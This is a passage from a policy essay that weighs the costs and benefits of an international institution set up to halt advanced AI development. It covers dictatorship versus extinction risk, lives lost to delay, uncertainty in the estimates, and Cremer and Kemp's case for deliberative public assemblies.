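The comparison treats a percentage point of risk from the institution as being as bad as a point of risk from AI, although extinction is permanent and countries have recovered from most dictatorships. If the institution's typical disaster were only a tenth as bad, the allowance would rise from 1.5 points to 15. This adjustment would no longer apply if rulers could use AI to make their power permanent. Whether a tyranny armed with AI could ever fall may therefore matter more than whether the unmanaged risk is 5% or 10%.

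The sum also leaves out the benefits lost during a halt. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, reducing its risk by 1.5 percentage points saves 18 million lives on average. That is far more than the five million people who would die because of a five-year halt if advanced AI could prevent a million deaths a year. At an unmanaged risk of 1%, the halt saves only 1.8 million lives and causes more deaths than it prevents. The calculation assumes that the halt delays medicine even if secret projects defeat its purpose. Counting future generations would give extinction far more weight.

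The harms would fall unevenly. Sick people would suffer much of the harm from delay, and dissidents much of the harm from surveillance. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, but nearly four-fifths of the world's population lives elsewhere.

The inputs are also uncertain, and using their averages can mislead. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, the unmanaged risk is 19% and governments, alarmed by what they see, have a 50% chance of making the institution work. In the other, the risk is 1% and the chance is 10%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, but the institution now removes 2.4 points of risk instead of 1.5, because it is more likely to work where the risk is higher. It could remove less than 1.5 points if the most dangerous AI gave the least warning. Cremer and Kemp warn that numbers can make personal guesses seem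 more certain than they are. The calculation can't make any of these guesses reliable, but it is useful for finding which ones matter.

Somebody also has to decide which risk to take. Cremer and Kemp want proposals of this kind to go before deliberative assemblies and a wider public, since ordinary people would bear the consequences. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements than small groups of experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept extreme measures that might harm them. An assembly could work for a treaty that takes years to negotiate, but not for a decision about an intelligence report that has to be made the same night. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let a free assembly overrule it, and the US government might not either.

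Such an assembly might approve an ambitious design. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments, and most Americans already think AI is advancing too quickly. A well-informed public might accept a long halt but refuse the surveillance needed to enforce it. It might also object that nobody asked its permission before companies began trying to build superintelligence.
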